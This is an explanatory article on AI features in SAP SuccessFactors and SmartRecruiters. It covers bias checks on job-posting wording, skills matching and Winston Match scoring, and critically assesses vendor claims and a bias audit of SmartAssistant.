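# AI in SAP's HR software: job postings, skill matching, hiring bias and the EU AI Act

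## SuccessFactors and SAP's tools for wording job postings

SuccessFactors is a suite of cloud software for human resources that the German company SAP sells to employers. It covers recruiting, pay, learning, performance reviews and career planning. SAP has built artificial intelligence into much of the suite. In recruiting, the software now drafts job descriptions, picks out the skills in a CV and compares applicants with vacancies.

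The recruiting part of SuccessFactors is an applicant tracking system, in which an employer posts jobs, receives applications and records each step of the hiring. Hiring starts with a requisition, the internal record of a vacancy. It holds the job title, description, required skills and other fields, and it can draw on job profiles that the company keeps centrally. A recruiter, usually in HR, prepares the requisition with the hiring manager, who will supervise the new employee. The public posting on the employer's career site comes from this record. Applicants upload their CVs on that site. The recruiter screens them from a list attached to the requisition and sends some on to interviewers, who enter their ratings in the same system. In September 2025 SAP also acquired SmartRecruiters, a separate recruiting platform that it now connects to the suite.

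Biased wording in a job posting discourages members of some group from applying, whether or not the writer meant it to. Bias in choosing among applicants is a separate problem, and an employer can have either without the other. A tool that edits postings can affect only who applies, so an employer with unbiased postings may still turn down women more often than men.

### Job Analyzer

In May 2016 SAP announced that it would use text mining and machine learning to check job descriptions and performance reviews for bias, starting with gender bias, according to *SAP SuccessFactors to Address Workplace Bias, Gender Diversity* (Maisto, 2016). Steven Hunt, a senior vice president at SuccessFactors, said that people write job descriptions in masculine or feminine terms depending on who has traditionally done the job, and that women are less likely to apply when a description has many words like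 "aggressive" and "competitive". In August, *SAP Is Building Bias Filters Into Its HR Software* (Clancy, 2016) compared the planned alerts to a grammar checker. They would flag terms such as "rock star" and "ninja", and the software might suggest other nouns. SAP later called the wider programme Business Beyond Bias.

A year later, on 11 October 2017, SAP (2017) announced Job Analyzer, a feature of SuccessFactors Recruiting that would flag gender-biased language and help employers "eliminate unconscious bias in recruiting". A beta version followed in the last quarter of the year. Saha (2017) reports in *SAP introduces 'Job Analyser' to find gender bias in job posts* that it worked only in the United States and in English, and checked only for gender bias, though it also suggested relevant skills and compared a requisition with similar ones.

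Burlacu and Tripathi, writing for SAP during the beta test, explained that the company had not simply compiled a list of masculine and feminine words because the same word can carry different weight in different industries and contexts. They wrote that a machine-learning system could instead learn from past job descriptions, each labeled by whether it had drawn mostly men or mostly women, and from everyday language on the web, where some words are associated more with men and others with women. The software used these patterns to estimate how masculine or feminine a phrase was, and it highlighted suspect phrases as the recruiter wrote.

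A system that learns from past applicant pools cannot easily separate the effect of a posting's wording from that of the occupation if it has data only on the text and the applicants. A posting for a surgeon, for example, may draw mostly men for reasons unrelated to its adjectives. Burlacu and Tripathi conceded that "doctor" and "leader" could come out as masculine. They suggested treating such results as a lesson about society's habits, which is reasonable but doesn't help a hospital that needs to advertise for a doctor. Beta customers also complained that the tool offered no replacement words, and some recruiters did not believe that certain flagged words were biased. SAP had planned to offer replacements in 2016 but postponed them to a later release.

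SAP gave no error rate for Job Analyzer in its press release, and Burlacu and Tripathi gave none either, so employers had no figure for how many harmless words the tool would flag or how many harmful ones it would miss. Saha reported that in December 2017 SAP was still working with customers to measure the benefit.

### Does the wording change who applies?

The research behind such tools is largely by the psychologists Gaucher, Friesen and Kay. Their 2011 paper, *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality*, reports five studies, two on real advertisements and three on students. They first listed stereotypically masculine words (such as "competitive", "dominant" and "leader") and feminine ones (such as "support", "understand" and "interpersonal"), then counted them in 493 advertisements from two Canadian job sites. Masculine words made up 0.97%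 of the text in advertisements for male-dominated jobs and 0.70% in those for female-dominated jobs. The share of feminine words did not differ significantly. A second count, of 3,640 advertisements for student placements at the University of Waterloo, showed the same pattern, with masculine words at 1.12% for male-dominated jobs and 0.91% for female-dominated ones.

The experiments used pairs of advertisements for the same job, one with masculine and one with feminine wording. In the first, 43 students estimated that women held 43% of the jobs in the masculine versions and 49% in the feminine ones. In the second, with 96 students, women rated the appeal of the masculine versions 4.16 out of 7 and the feminine versions 4.50, while men slightly preferred the masculine versions. In the third, 118 women each read one of two advertisements for an estate agent, and rated the masculine version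 3.86 and the feminine version 4.34. The wording did not affect whether these women thought they had the skills, but those who read the masculine version expected to belong less, which statistically accounted for part of its lower appeal. All three experiments measured opinions, and no participant had to apply for a job.

The experiments measured how appealing people found the advertisements, not whether they applied. The test advertisements also used far more gendered words than real ones. Masculine words made up about 8.4% of the masculine versions, or roughly six to ten words in a text of about a hundred, compared with about one in a real advertisement of that length. On the Canadian sites, Gaucher and colleagues found about one more masculine word in every 370 or so in advertisements for male-dominated jobs than in those for female-dominated jobs. Their experiments show that heavy use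 of masculine words puts women off somewhat, but they don't show what effect ordinary use has on people looking for actual work.

In *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, Emilio Castilla and Hye Jin Rho scored the wording of 296,000 postings on a North American recruiting platform and followed the behaviour of 487,000 job seekers over two years. When a posting's femininity score rose by one standard deviation, a woman's probability of inquiring about the job, compared with a man's, rose by 0.3%, according to MIT Sloan's *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn't help attract more women*. Castilla and Rho then advertised a part-time research assistant job to 2,500 people on a crowd-work site. About 1,500 clicked to learn more, and each saw a masculine, feminine or neutral description at random. The wording had no statistically significant effect on whether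 women applied. The experiment tested only one job, and with roughly 500 people per version it could have missed a modest effect, but the much larger platform study also found only a small one.

Two experiments in other languages make the evidence less clear. Both tested changes to grammar, since Spanish and German job titles traditionally use the masculine form for everyone. In *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments*, Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023) randomised all 2,535 advertisements submitted to a Latin American technology job board between April and November 2020. Half kept their usual wording, and staff edited the other half into gender-neutral language, changing "ingeniero" to "ingeniera/o", for example. Across the whole sample, the edits had no effect on women's share of applicants. But where only about a fifth of similar advertisements posted around the same time had neutral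 wording, the edits raised women's share by 3.7 percentage points, from a base of 14.6%. Del Carpio and Fujiwara suggest that women take the neutral form as a sign of a welcoming employer, and that it stops being a useful sign once every advertisement uses it.

In *The Gender of Opportunity*, Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026) ran an experiment with 1,898 German job advertisements, varying only the form of the job title. They randomly gave 894 advertisements a gender-fair title, such as "Entwickler:in" instead of "Entwickler" (developer), and kept the masculine form in the other 1,004. Women's applications for jobs in business and management rose by roughly 50%, and men's did not fall. There was no comparable effect in marketing and sales or in IT as a whole, although IT jobs at companies outside the IT industry did attract more women. The average effect across all categories was zero. Gorny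 and colleagues had planned the split by category in advance but had not predicted where an effect would appear, so the 50% increase needs to be replicated before employers rely on it.

If the signalling account is right, careful wording becomes uninformative once a vendor of software like Job Analyzer persuades thousands of employers to adopt it, because their postings no longer stand out. Neither experiment tested English adjectives, though, and the field evidence on those favours Castilla and Rho. Removing "dominant" from a posting is easy and probably harmless, but it is unlikely to change the applicant pool much.

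### From flagging words to writing the text

SAP has since moved from marking words to producing whole descriptions with generative AI. An administrator first chooses which requisition fields the software may use. When a recruiter or hiring manager clicks "Enhance Job Description", the model uses the contents of those fields to write a fuller description, with industry-specific keywords that should make the posting easier to find. SAP's training material lists the licence and settings the feature needs but no separate approval step for the text, so whoever is working on the requisition has to check it before the job goes public.

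That check matters because the button can introduce errors. For a time, it turned German descriptions into English ones. SAP traced this to the prompt (the standing instructions sent to the model with each request) and scheduled a correction for its 2505 release, according to SAP's *Enhancing Job Description with AI does not work for Deutsch*. Anyone who reads German would notice that error at once, but a shift in tone or an invented requirement is easier to miss.

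Job Analyzer, meanwhile, had deteriorated. SAP's *Recruitment Job Analyser not working as expected*, a support note that also refers to the 2505 release, describes a requisition in which the tool flagged nothing although the text contained words like "dominant" and "sympathetic". SAP called this a known issue and blamed "outdated libraries", which could mean software components or lists of words. It encouraged customers to use its generative writing assistant instead, saying that the assistant also considers race and ethnicity, but gave no test results to support this. The assistant requires a licence for what SAP calls AI units.

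SAP makes stronger claims in its marketing than in its support notes. SAP's *Generate enhanced job descriptions using generative AI* uses the heading "Bias-Free Job Descriptions", but the text below it promises only to reduce potentially biased language. It also advertises time and cost savings of "up to 90%". A related feature, Text Analyzer, scans text boxes, prompts and the AI's own output in supported parts of SuccessFactors and suggests replacements for biased or harmful phrases. Job Analyzer's first users had missed having such suggestions. SAP's *Detect and correct bias in workplace communications with AI* credits Text Analyzer with a 30% reduction in voluntary turnover linked to biased communication, but gives no measurement method.

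A second scan makes sense because language models can introduce loaded wording themselves, though it is hard to say how often they do. *Uncovering Gender Bias in AI-Generated Job Ads*, a student poster by Yanni from the University of Vienna, applied the word lists of Gaucher and colleagues to 836 advertisements written by GPT-4 and 839 written by people. By these lists, 78.5% of the GPT-4 texts counted as masculine, against 15.1% of the human ones. This is thin evidence, however. The lists class "analytical" and "decisions" as masculine, so advertisements written in business prose will score as masculine whether or not women mind the wording. Yanni also had to exclude the heading "Responsibilities:" because it distorted the count.

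Researchers can train a model to score better on a given measure, but choosing the right measure is difficult. *Foundation Models at Work* (2025) describes a method for tuning GPT-2, a small and now very old model, to write job descriptions that reach a more diverse pool of candidates. A simulated recommendation engine evaluated the descriptions, so the result is weak evidence of how real applicants would respond.

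AI drafts can save employers time without improving their job postings. Wiles and Horton, in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, ran a large experiment on an online labour market in which randomly chosen employers could start from an AI-written draft. These employers were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but the number of matches between employers and workers did not rise. The extra jobs came from employers who were less serious about hiring, and the posts were more generic and less informative, which wasted job seekers' time. SAP's claim that its tool saves time is therefore believable, though the amount it claims may not be.

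### What a rewrite catches and what it misses

An invented posting makes the limits of such tools easier to see:

> Rock-star sales analyst wanted! You will crush the competition and dominate our regional market. Bachelor's degree required. Native English speaker. Must be available most evenings at short notice.

A competent writing tool might turn it into this:

> We are looking for a sales analyst. You will study our regional market and help the sales team win customers. Bachelor's degree required. Fluent English. Must be available most evenings at short notice.

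Job Analyzer was meant to flag language such as "rock star", "crush" and "dominate". A gender check wouldn't cover "native English speaker", but a tool that considers ethnicity should flag it, since many people speak excellent English as a second language. The degree requirement and the evening hours remain because nothing is wrong with their wording. Whether a sales analyst needs a degree depends on the work, and the software's only information about the work comes from the requisition. If the recruiter has entered a degree in one of the chosen fields, the software uses it as context for the new text. The evening hours will deter many people with small children, however they are worded. Only the hiring manager can say whether either condition is necessary.

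Dropping needless requirements from job postings brings in more applicants. Abraham, Hallermeier and Stein (2024), in *Words matter*, randomly showed 60,000 viewers one of two versions of the advertisements for more than 600 corporate jobs at Uber. The shorter version left out optional and superfluous qualifications. Applications rose by 7%, with similar increases among men and women, so the share of women did not noticeably rise. The shorter version also drew in less skilled women and lost some highly skilled ones, according to the study's registry entry, *Job Credentials In the Labor Market*.

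SuccessFactors also extracts skills from the job description for its skills matching. SAP warns in its training material that "Self Motivation" may appear among these skills even when the employer's job profile does not include it. A stock phrase from a generated draft could therefore become a requirement.

The tone of a posting may also affect a model that scores candidates. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small language models rate how well jobs suited candidates whose profiles differed only in gender. The models gave women lower scores when the posting used masculine-style language, and cooperative language partly reversed the penalty. However, the job titles changed along with the wording, for example from "Regional Director" to "Patient Care Coordinator". The profiles also stated each candidate's gender explicitly,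 which Kitahara and Yamaguchi identified as the main cause of the bias. They did not test SAP's software.

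## How the software infers skills and scores applicants

Software that compares people with jobs can perform up to four operations. It extracts the skills that an applicant lists in a CV, such as "Excel". It infers skills that the applicant left out, for example that someone who has worked as an accountant can probably read a balance sheet. It compares these skills with those the job requires. Finally, it ranks the applicants, which determines whom the recruiter sees first. A recruiter can check an extracted skill against the CV in seconds, but cannot check an applicant's rank as quickly.

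The skills matching feature in SuccessFactors mostly extracts and compares skills. It also does a little inference, suggesting skills related to those it has found. SAP doesn't describe an overall score for it. Winston Match, the matching tool in SmartRecruiters, extracts, compares, infers and scores. Its predecessor, SmartAssistant, did the same in a simpler form.

### Skills matching in SuccessFactors

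SAP has offered skills matching in SuccessFactors Recruiting since the first half of 2024. The software first extracts skills from the job description in the requisition, using a "universal taxonomy", a standard list of skills that records which ones are related. The recruiter reviews these skills, removes any that do not belong and adds others, up to a limit of 100. The recruiter then marks the most important ones as primary skills, and the rest count as secondary.

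When an applicant uploads a CV to the employer's career site, the software extracts skills from it and lists them in a section called "My Skills". The applicant can delete entries, search for more, or accept suggestions of related skills. An application holds at most 25 skills, so an applicant can match at most a quarter of the skills in a requisition that lists 100. SAP notes that some applicants cannot edit the list, including those who use the Quick Apply function and those whom a recruiter forwards from another vacancy.

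The recruiter can then add a column to the list of applicants that shows each person's exact matches and missing skills. The full application also shows "relevant" skills, which the job does not require but which relate to it, and "unmatched" skills, which may be unrelated. SAP says on its product page that the feature also suggests skills that applicants could easily acquire. For a job that requires the programming language Python, an applicant who lists Python is an exact match. An applicant who lists R, another language for data analysis, has a related skill and could perhaps learn Python quickly. SAP does not explain how the software predicts which skills a person could easily learn.

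Applicants can edit their skills to correct the software's mistakes, but this makes the matches depend partly on what people are willing to claim. The career site can display the skills a job requires beside those found in the CV, so anyone who wants more exact matches can see what to add. A modest applicant may leave out a skill they have and appear to lack it.

### The Talent Intelligence Hub

SuccessFactors also holds skills data on current employees. The Talent Intelligence Hub is the central store of skills, competencies and similar attributes that other parts of the suite use. Few employees keep a skills profile up to date, so the software suggests skills they are likely to have. These suggestions can then be used in career and succession planning. An employee who hopes to lead a team can see which of the required skills she lacks, and a company that needs a successor to its head of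 payroll can look for people whose skills nearly match the job's requirements.

A mistaken inference can do more lasting damage here than in a single job application, because an employee whose profile lacks an important skill could miss out on several openings without applying for any, and might never learn why.

The hub is only loosely connected to applicant matching, because the skills the software extracts for a requisition come from SAP's universal taxonomy, not from the employer's own library. A skill the employer has defined in the hub affects the match only if it appears in the job description or the recruiter adds an equivalent by hand, so SAP advises employers to include centrally kept skills in their job descriptions. In its release for the first half of 2026, SAP (2026) added a single interface for managing skills and applying common standards to them across SuccessFactors and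 partner applications.

### The purchase of SmartRecruiters

SAP completed its purchase of SmartRecruiters on 11 September 2025. In the announcement, SAP (2025) promised to integrate the platform into SuccessFactors and keep selling it as a standalone product that also works with other companies' HR systems. SmartRecruiters had about 4,000 customers at the time.

Early in 2026 SAP announced that SuccessFactors and SmartRecruiters were connected. Recruiters and managers log in once for both. Job families, cost centres, locations and user accounts with their permissions pass automatically from SuccessFactors to SmartRecruiters. The release for the first half of the year also linked SmartRecruiters to Employee Central, which holds the employee records, and to the software for onboarding new staff. According to *SmartRecruiters and SAP SuccessFactors Connectivity* (chloekimber, 2026), SAP made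 the first complete delivery of what it had planned in mid-2026. In *Understanding the SmartRecruiters for SAP SuccessFactors Standard Product Connectors*, maggie_vandecasteele (2026) explains that the links are ready-made connectors rather than custom integrations.

Customers can keep using the older recruiting software, as SAP says that it will honour all contracts and that "customers will not be required to migrate". But SAP clearly favours SmartRecruiters. In October 2026 its community site carried a migration guide, *From SAP SuccessFactors Recruiting to SmartRecruiters* (Julia, 2026), which calls SmartRecruiters SAP's answer to a changed market for recruiting technology. For now, employers that recruit with SAP software may be using either of two matching systems, which work quite differently.

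### SmartAssistant

SmartRecruiters released SmartAssistant in 2018 and sold it as an add-on. SmartRecruiters (2025) explained in a January white paper that the software read the title, description and qualifications in the job advertisement, and the employment history, education and other text in the CV. It extracted skills from both and translated them into the terms of ESCO, a European Commission classification that covers nearly 14,000 skills and more than 3,000 occupations. The translation matters because comparing the raw words would not match "bookkeeping" in an advertisement with "kept the accounts" in a CV.

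A deep-learning model, a kind of statistical model with many layers, then compared the two sets of skills. SmartRecruiters had trained it on past applications to predict whether a person would get through CV screening. The comparison produced a match score of one to five stars, which applicants generally did not see. If the employer changed the relevant parts of the advertisement, the software recalculated the score.

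SmartRecruiters removed names, ages, sex, ethnicity, universities and employers from the training data. It also made job titles neutral, so that a waiter and a waitress counted as the same occupation. It did not train the model to predict who would be hired, because "interviews are often subject to human bias" and it could not tell how much that bias would affect the results.

That reasoning is sound but incomplete, because people also make the screening decisions. A recruiter who dislikes career gaps will reject applicants for them at the CV stage, and a model trained on those rejections can learn to do the same. The training data also came from SmartAssistant's own customers, so some of the recruiters may have seen its scores when they made the decisions it learned from.

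SmartRecruiters called its star rating a "confidence interval", which in statistics means a range of plausible values. It said that it judged its models by precision and recall, two standard measures of accuracy, but it published neither figure in the white paper. Precision is the share of people marked by the model as likely to pass who do pass, and recall is the share of people who pass whom the model had marked. ConductorAI's *AEDT Bias Audit* (2023), an outside test of the tool for bias, notes that scores for different jobs are not directly comparable.

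### Winston Match

Winston Match relies more heavily on inference. According to SAP's *Introducing Winston Match*, a training course for users, the software assembles each applicant's skills from three sources:

- **The CV.** The software extracts 29 skills from a typical CV, including those mentioned only in descriptions of past jobs.
- **Previous job titles.** It treats a graphic designer as highly likely to know Adobe Photoshop and moderately likely to have a specialised skill such as logo design.
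- **Other skills.** From HubSpot and Salesforce, two programs that companies use to manage customer contacts, it infers customer relationship management and digital marketing.

The software also estimates how good the applicant is at each skill, based on the time spent in jobs that use it and the applicant's level in similar skills. The profile can include skills the applicant lacks but "could quickly learn". These estimates come from patterns in hundreds of millions of CVs and job postings.

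Software that infers skills from a job title credits a person with the skills typical of that job. If 80% of graphic designers know Photoshop, software that credits all of them with it will be wrong about one in five. It will also miss unusual skills, such as those of a warehouse clerk who has taught herself to program but left it off her CV. Inference helps people with thin CVs and ordinary careers more than it helps people whose abilities don't fit their job titles.

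The software then scores skills, experience and education separately and combines the results into one match score. The recruiter sees this as one to four stars, which stand for low, medium, high and very high. The software orders the list by the exact number behind the stars, so two applicants with three stars each may be far apart in it. In an example from the course, an applicant rated very high on skills and experience but low on education gets three stars, so weak formal education can apparently keep a strong applicant from getting the top rating.

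Recruiters can open a report that lists the ten most relevant technical skills and the ten best transferable ones. For each skill, it shows the software's level of confidence and the source, which may be the CV, the job description or "AI inference". This helps recruiters give less weight to guesses. The tool also uses a large language model to summarize each applicant. SAP compares these summaries to the notes a recruiter would make after reading the CV and interviewing the person, but the tool writes them before any interview has taken place.

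### One applicant in both products

Lena, an invented applicant, wants the sales analyst job from the posting discussed earlier. The requisition lists Excel, data analysis and sales forecasting as primary skills, and customer relationship management, presentations and self-motivation as secondary ones. Lena has worked for two years at a hotel reception desk and three as a sales assistant at a furniture wholesaler. She has no degree. Her CV lists Excel, HubSpot and Salesforce. She also prepared her employer's sales forecasts, but she describes this on her CV as "monthly figures".

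SuccessFactors extracts Excel, HubSpot and Salesforce, and suggests customer relationship management as a related skill, which Lena accepts. The recruiter now sees two exact matches out of six. Sales forecasting appears as missing because neither Lena nor the software connected it with "monthly figures". Self-motivation is missing too, since it came from a stock phrase in the job description and Lena did not think to list it. She could have added both before sending the application.

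Winston Match extracts the same three skills, then infers customer relationship management and digital marketing from HubSpot and Salesforce, though she has never done any digital marketing. From her three years as a sales assistant it might also infer some ability in sales forecasting, which would be correct and would make up for her vague CV. She might score high on skills and experience but low on education, and receive three stars. If thirty other applicants also have three stars, her exact score determines whether she ranks first or last among them. The recruiter cannot tell from the stars how far she scored below the person ranked above her.

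The SuccessFactors result is cruder but easier to correct, because Lena can see and edit her list of skills. Winston Match may assess her more accurately overall, but it can also infer that she has done work she has never done, and she may not find out until an interviewer asks about it.

### What Winston Match learns from

SAP's course says the algorithms that produce the overall score are "trained on large datasets of real hiring outcomes". SmartRecruiters had rejected hiring as a training target for SmartAssistant months before Winston Match arrived, and the course does not explain the change.

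SmartRecruiters' *Subprocessors* (2025), a list of the outside companies that handle customers' data, names AdeptID as a supplier for Winston Match, with the task "Supporting in screening and ranking applicants". SmartRecruiters began working with AdeptID in 2025. AdeptID is a Boston company that sells matching technology for use inside other firms' hiring software. Credo AI, which helped AdeptID with its compliance, says in its case study *How (And Why) AdeptID Achieved EU AI Act Compliance for Talent Matching* that AdeptID's models learn from past placements and hiring decisions across hundreds of millions of records. In a 2024 interview on the podcast The Tech Optimist, AdeptID's chief executive, Fernando Rodriguez-Villa, said that until a couple of years earlier its technology had learned mostly from simple facts such as "whether someone got a job or not", but that it had since begun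 to use recruiters' notes as well.

All this closely matches SAP's description of Winston Match. But neither SAP nor SmartRecruiters has said that AdeptID's model produces the score or that this is why the target changed, so both are inferences. SAP may also be using "hiring outcomes" loosely, to include passing CV screening.

As a training target, being hired is closer to what an employer cares about than passing the first CV review. But it adds the interviewers' preferences to the recruiter's, which SmartRecruiters had wanted to keep out. SAP's course does not specify whether Winston Match removes universities and employers as SmartAssistant did. A vendor can also avoid training on past decisions. Lever, a competitor, uses another company's general-purpose language model to compare each CV with the job, and its *Talent Fit AI Brief* rules out any training on hiring outcomes. This avoids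 copying the hiring decisions of Lever's customers, though the language model has learned patterns from other text.

### The claim of 85% accuracy

At a trade fair in September 2025, SmartRecruiters advertised "85% accuracy in match results". Its press release for the event, *Redefining Talent Acquisition* (2025), defines this as the share of cases in which the employer hired the top-ranked candidate. Because recruiters were using the tool when they chose, the figure partly measures how often they went along with its ranking. An accuracy of 85% would be remarkable if an independent panel had chosen the best applicants without seeing the ranking.

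A list in random order can produce a respectable figure by the same method. Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 50 of them could do it. A recruiter who reads from the top and hires the first suitable person will choose the top-ranked applicant half the time, so the random list is "50% accurate". If the recruiter instead picked one of the 50 suitable people without seeing any order, the top-ranked applicant would get the job only 1% of the time, so the difference comes entirely from starting at the top.

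Recruiters interview several people and would reject a hopeless applicant even at the top of the list, so the 85% probably reflects some real ability to find plausible candidates. It is impossible to tell how much, because the press release leaves out the number of jobs, the employers, the size of the applicant pools and whether the figure includes postings with many openings. Including those would raise the figure, since a shop that hires fifty Christmas staff from one posting will nearly always hire the top applicant.

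The order of the list matters most when there are many applicants. SmartRecruiters stated in its white paper that employers cannot use SmartAssistant's scores to reject people automatically. Frasers Group, a British retailer, used the tool to shortlist and hire more than 20,000 people in its first year with SmartRecruiters, and its head of talent called the tool an "automated method of sifting and selecting". If a recruiter fills every place from the top of a long list, the applicants at the bottom miss out even if nobody rejects them.

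SmartRecruiters could run a fairer test by scoring the applicants for a random selection of jobs, hiding the scores from recruiters, and then checking how the software had ranked the people who were hired. This would still measure only how well its rankings match recruiters' choices. To find out whether the software identifies good employees, an employer would have to compare the job performance of high-ranked and low-ranked hires.

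SAP's course also claims that Winston Match gives recruiters "a 90% confidence level in candidate ratings", but does not explain the number. A similar figure appears in a case study by Per Scholas, an American charity that trains people for technology jobs and uses AdeptID to match its graduates with employers. In that study, 90% of staff said they trusted the tool to identify strong matches. The two figures may be unrelated, but if SAP's has a similar origin, it measures how much people trust the tool rather than how often it is right.

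### Claims about time

The vendors' figures for time saved are more plausible, since sorting CVs by machine is quicker than reading them all, but they are still marketing claims. In the headline of a product page, SAP advertises that skills matching in SuccessFactors cuts the time spent assessing applications by 80%. Further down, it advertises a 70% cut in recruiters' reviewing and matching time. SAP also promises on the page that roles previously delayed by imprecise screening will be filled 25% faster, and that hires with a poor skills fit will fall by 3%. It does not explain there how it calculated any of these figures.

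SmartRecruiters claims that Winston Match reduces the time to review applicants from four hours to forty minutes, which matches the "up to six times" figure in SAP's course. SmartRecruiters also reports in its white paper that an unnamed maker of consumer goods cut screening from 48 days to 13 after adopting SmartAssistant. This compares one company before and after the change, and the company may have changed other things at the same time or had fewer applicants.

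According to the press release with the 85% figure, automated matching and prioritisation also saved recruiters more than 3,900 hours in total. At three hours and twenty minutes per review, that is roughly 1,170 reviews. This is a small number for a company with 4,000 customers, and it suggests that few of them had used Winston Match much by September 2025.

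## Whether AI scores treat groups of applicants fairly

A match score can save time and find plausible candidates but still rank one group of applicants lower than another. In American employment law, adverse impact means that one group passes a selection process at a markedly lower rate than another, whether or not the employer intended it. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's pass rate divided by the highest pass rate of any group. If 60 of 120 men (50%) and 30 of 80 women (37.5%) pass a screening, the women's impact ratio is 37.5 divided by 50, or 0.75.

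Federal guidelines from the 1970s treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. This four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb, and a ratio above 0.8 doesn't prove that a method is fair. A lower ratio is a reason to investigate, but the employer can still defend the method by showing that the job requires what the method measures.

The impact ratio also does not measure accuracy. Software that ranked applicants at random would be useless, yet it would pass large groups at almost equal rates. A lifting test for furniture movers might predict performance well and still pass a much smaller share of women than men. Consistency, meaning that the same CV gets the same score each time, is also separate from the impact ratio, because software can consistently give one group lower scores.

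Outsiders can test consistency fairly easily. In early 2026 the campaign group Privacy International tested Manatal and Talenteria, two recruiting platforms from other vendors, for *Humanless Resources?* (2026). It created ten identical job listings and ten candidates with the same CV, then had each candidate apply to a different listing. Both platforms gave the CVs different scores, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. Both also preferred generic CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job description, even though these left out the names of employers and universities. Any tool that looks for overlap between a CV and a job advertisement could prefer such CVs. SAP's tools may do so too, but Privacy International did not test them.

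### The 2023 audit of SmartAssistant

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It requires employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test those tools for bias every year, and to publish a summary of the results. ConductorAI audited SmartAssistant that month, using the scores of 4,196,161 candidates at several employers over the previous year.

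SmartAssistant produces scores and no pass mark, so the audit counted candidates as passing if they scored above the median, the middle score of the whole dataset. Because scores for different jobs are not comparable, ConductorAI first adjusted them. It multiplied each candidate's score *s* by the overall median *M*, which was 66.0, and divided the result by *m*, the median for that type of job. A candidate therefore passed if

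*s* × *M* / *m* > *M*, which simplifies to *s* > *m*.

The overall median cancels out, so a candidate passes simply by scoring above the median for their own type of job. Someone who scored 60 where the median was 55 gets an adjusted score of 72 and passes, while someone who scored 75 where the median was 80 gets about 62 and does not. The adjustment is sensible, because without it a group could look bad just because its members applied to jobs where everyone scores low.

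Men and women both passed at a rate of 47%, with an impact ratio of 0.99 for men. The differences by race and ethnicity were larger:

| Group | Share above the median | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black or African American | 48% | 0.96 |
| Two or more races | 46% | 0.92 |
| White | 46% | 0.90 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 45% | 0.90 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 45% | 0.89 |
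| Native American or Alaska Native | 43% | 0.85 |

When ConductorAI combined sex with race, the lowest ratio was 0.82, for Native American men. Their pass rate was 41%, compared with 51% for Asian men.

No ratio fell below 0.8, which is a reasonably good result. But SmartRecruiters' white paper goes further, stating that SmartAssistant "has demonstrated no bias by gender or ethnic lines each year" and that it "passes" its annual audit. Local Law 144 sets no threshold for passing, and ConductorAI reported ratios without saying whether SmartAssistant passed. With 17,000 Native American men in the data, a gap of ten percentage points is far too large to be chance. The gap may come from job-relevant differences in experience, but the audit cannot show whether it does.

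ConductorAI had no race data for 268,596 candidates. They make up only about 6% of the total but outnumber the Native Americans in the table nine to one, so the true ratio for Native Americans could be quite different. The audit did not cover age or disability, which the law leaves out. Its results also do not apply to Winston Match, which scores applicants differently.

### Gaps that a pooled median hides

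Pooling many jobs can make opposite gaps cancel. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply for each of two jobs, and that half of each job's applicants score above its median:

| Job | Women above the median | Men above the median | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picker | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Financial analyst | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |

Each job on its own fails the four-fifths rule, even though the pooled figures for men and women are equal. The software favors women for warehouse jobs, but that doesn't help a woman who wants to be an analyst.

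Something similar happened at pymetrics, which screened applicants with online games measuring traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. An earlier pooled analysis by pymetrics researchers had also found no ratio below 0.8.

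The results changed when Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each position separately. In 10.6% of the positions with enough data, Black applicants had a ratio below 0.8 and the gap was too large to be chance. Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 14.7%. If the software had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most successful group in those positions, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward. Only 40% of applicants had reported their race, so there may be other gaps that don't show up in the data. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained the pattern using warehouse and finance jobs as examples in an interview with Dunham (2026) for *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

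SmartAssistant works on CVs and may have no such problem, but only a job-by-job analysis could show that.

The median is also the wrong cutoff when recruiters read from the top of the list. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply for a job, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the recruiter interviews the top 20 and only five of them are women, then 1% of the women and 3% of the men get an interview, and the ratio is 0.33. ConductorAI followed Local Law 144, which prescribes the median for tools that produce scores. SmartRecruiters could still publish the ratios for each type of job and for the top tenth of each list, which would be much more informative.

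### The case for matching software

Vendors say their tools are fairer than human screening because people are prejudiced, while the software compares skills, ignores names and leaves the decision to a recruiter.

Human screening is biased. Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies and, according to Bommasani and colleagues, found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in about 7% of positions. Some of those employers may have used algorithms, so recruiters may not be responsible for the whole effect. Even so, imperfect software could discriminate less than these employers did.

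A vendor's model can, however, spread its mistakes more widely than a prejudiced recruiter at one employer, because it may assess the same person for many employers. Bommasani and colleagues compared how often applicants were unsuccessful everywhere they applied with how often this would be expected if employers decided independently. The two rates were about the same in the data from Kline and colleagues, but at pymetrics applicants were unsuccessful everywhere more often than expected. Of the people who applied to ten positions there, 4% got no recommendation at all. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to cut the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

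SmartRecruiters says in its white paper that it does not build a separate model for each customer because small datasets are "inherently biased". That is a fair reason, but sharing a model means that any fault in it affects every employer that uses it. Scores would still vary somewhat between job advertisements.

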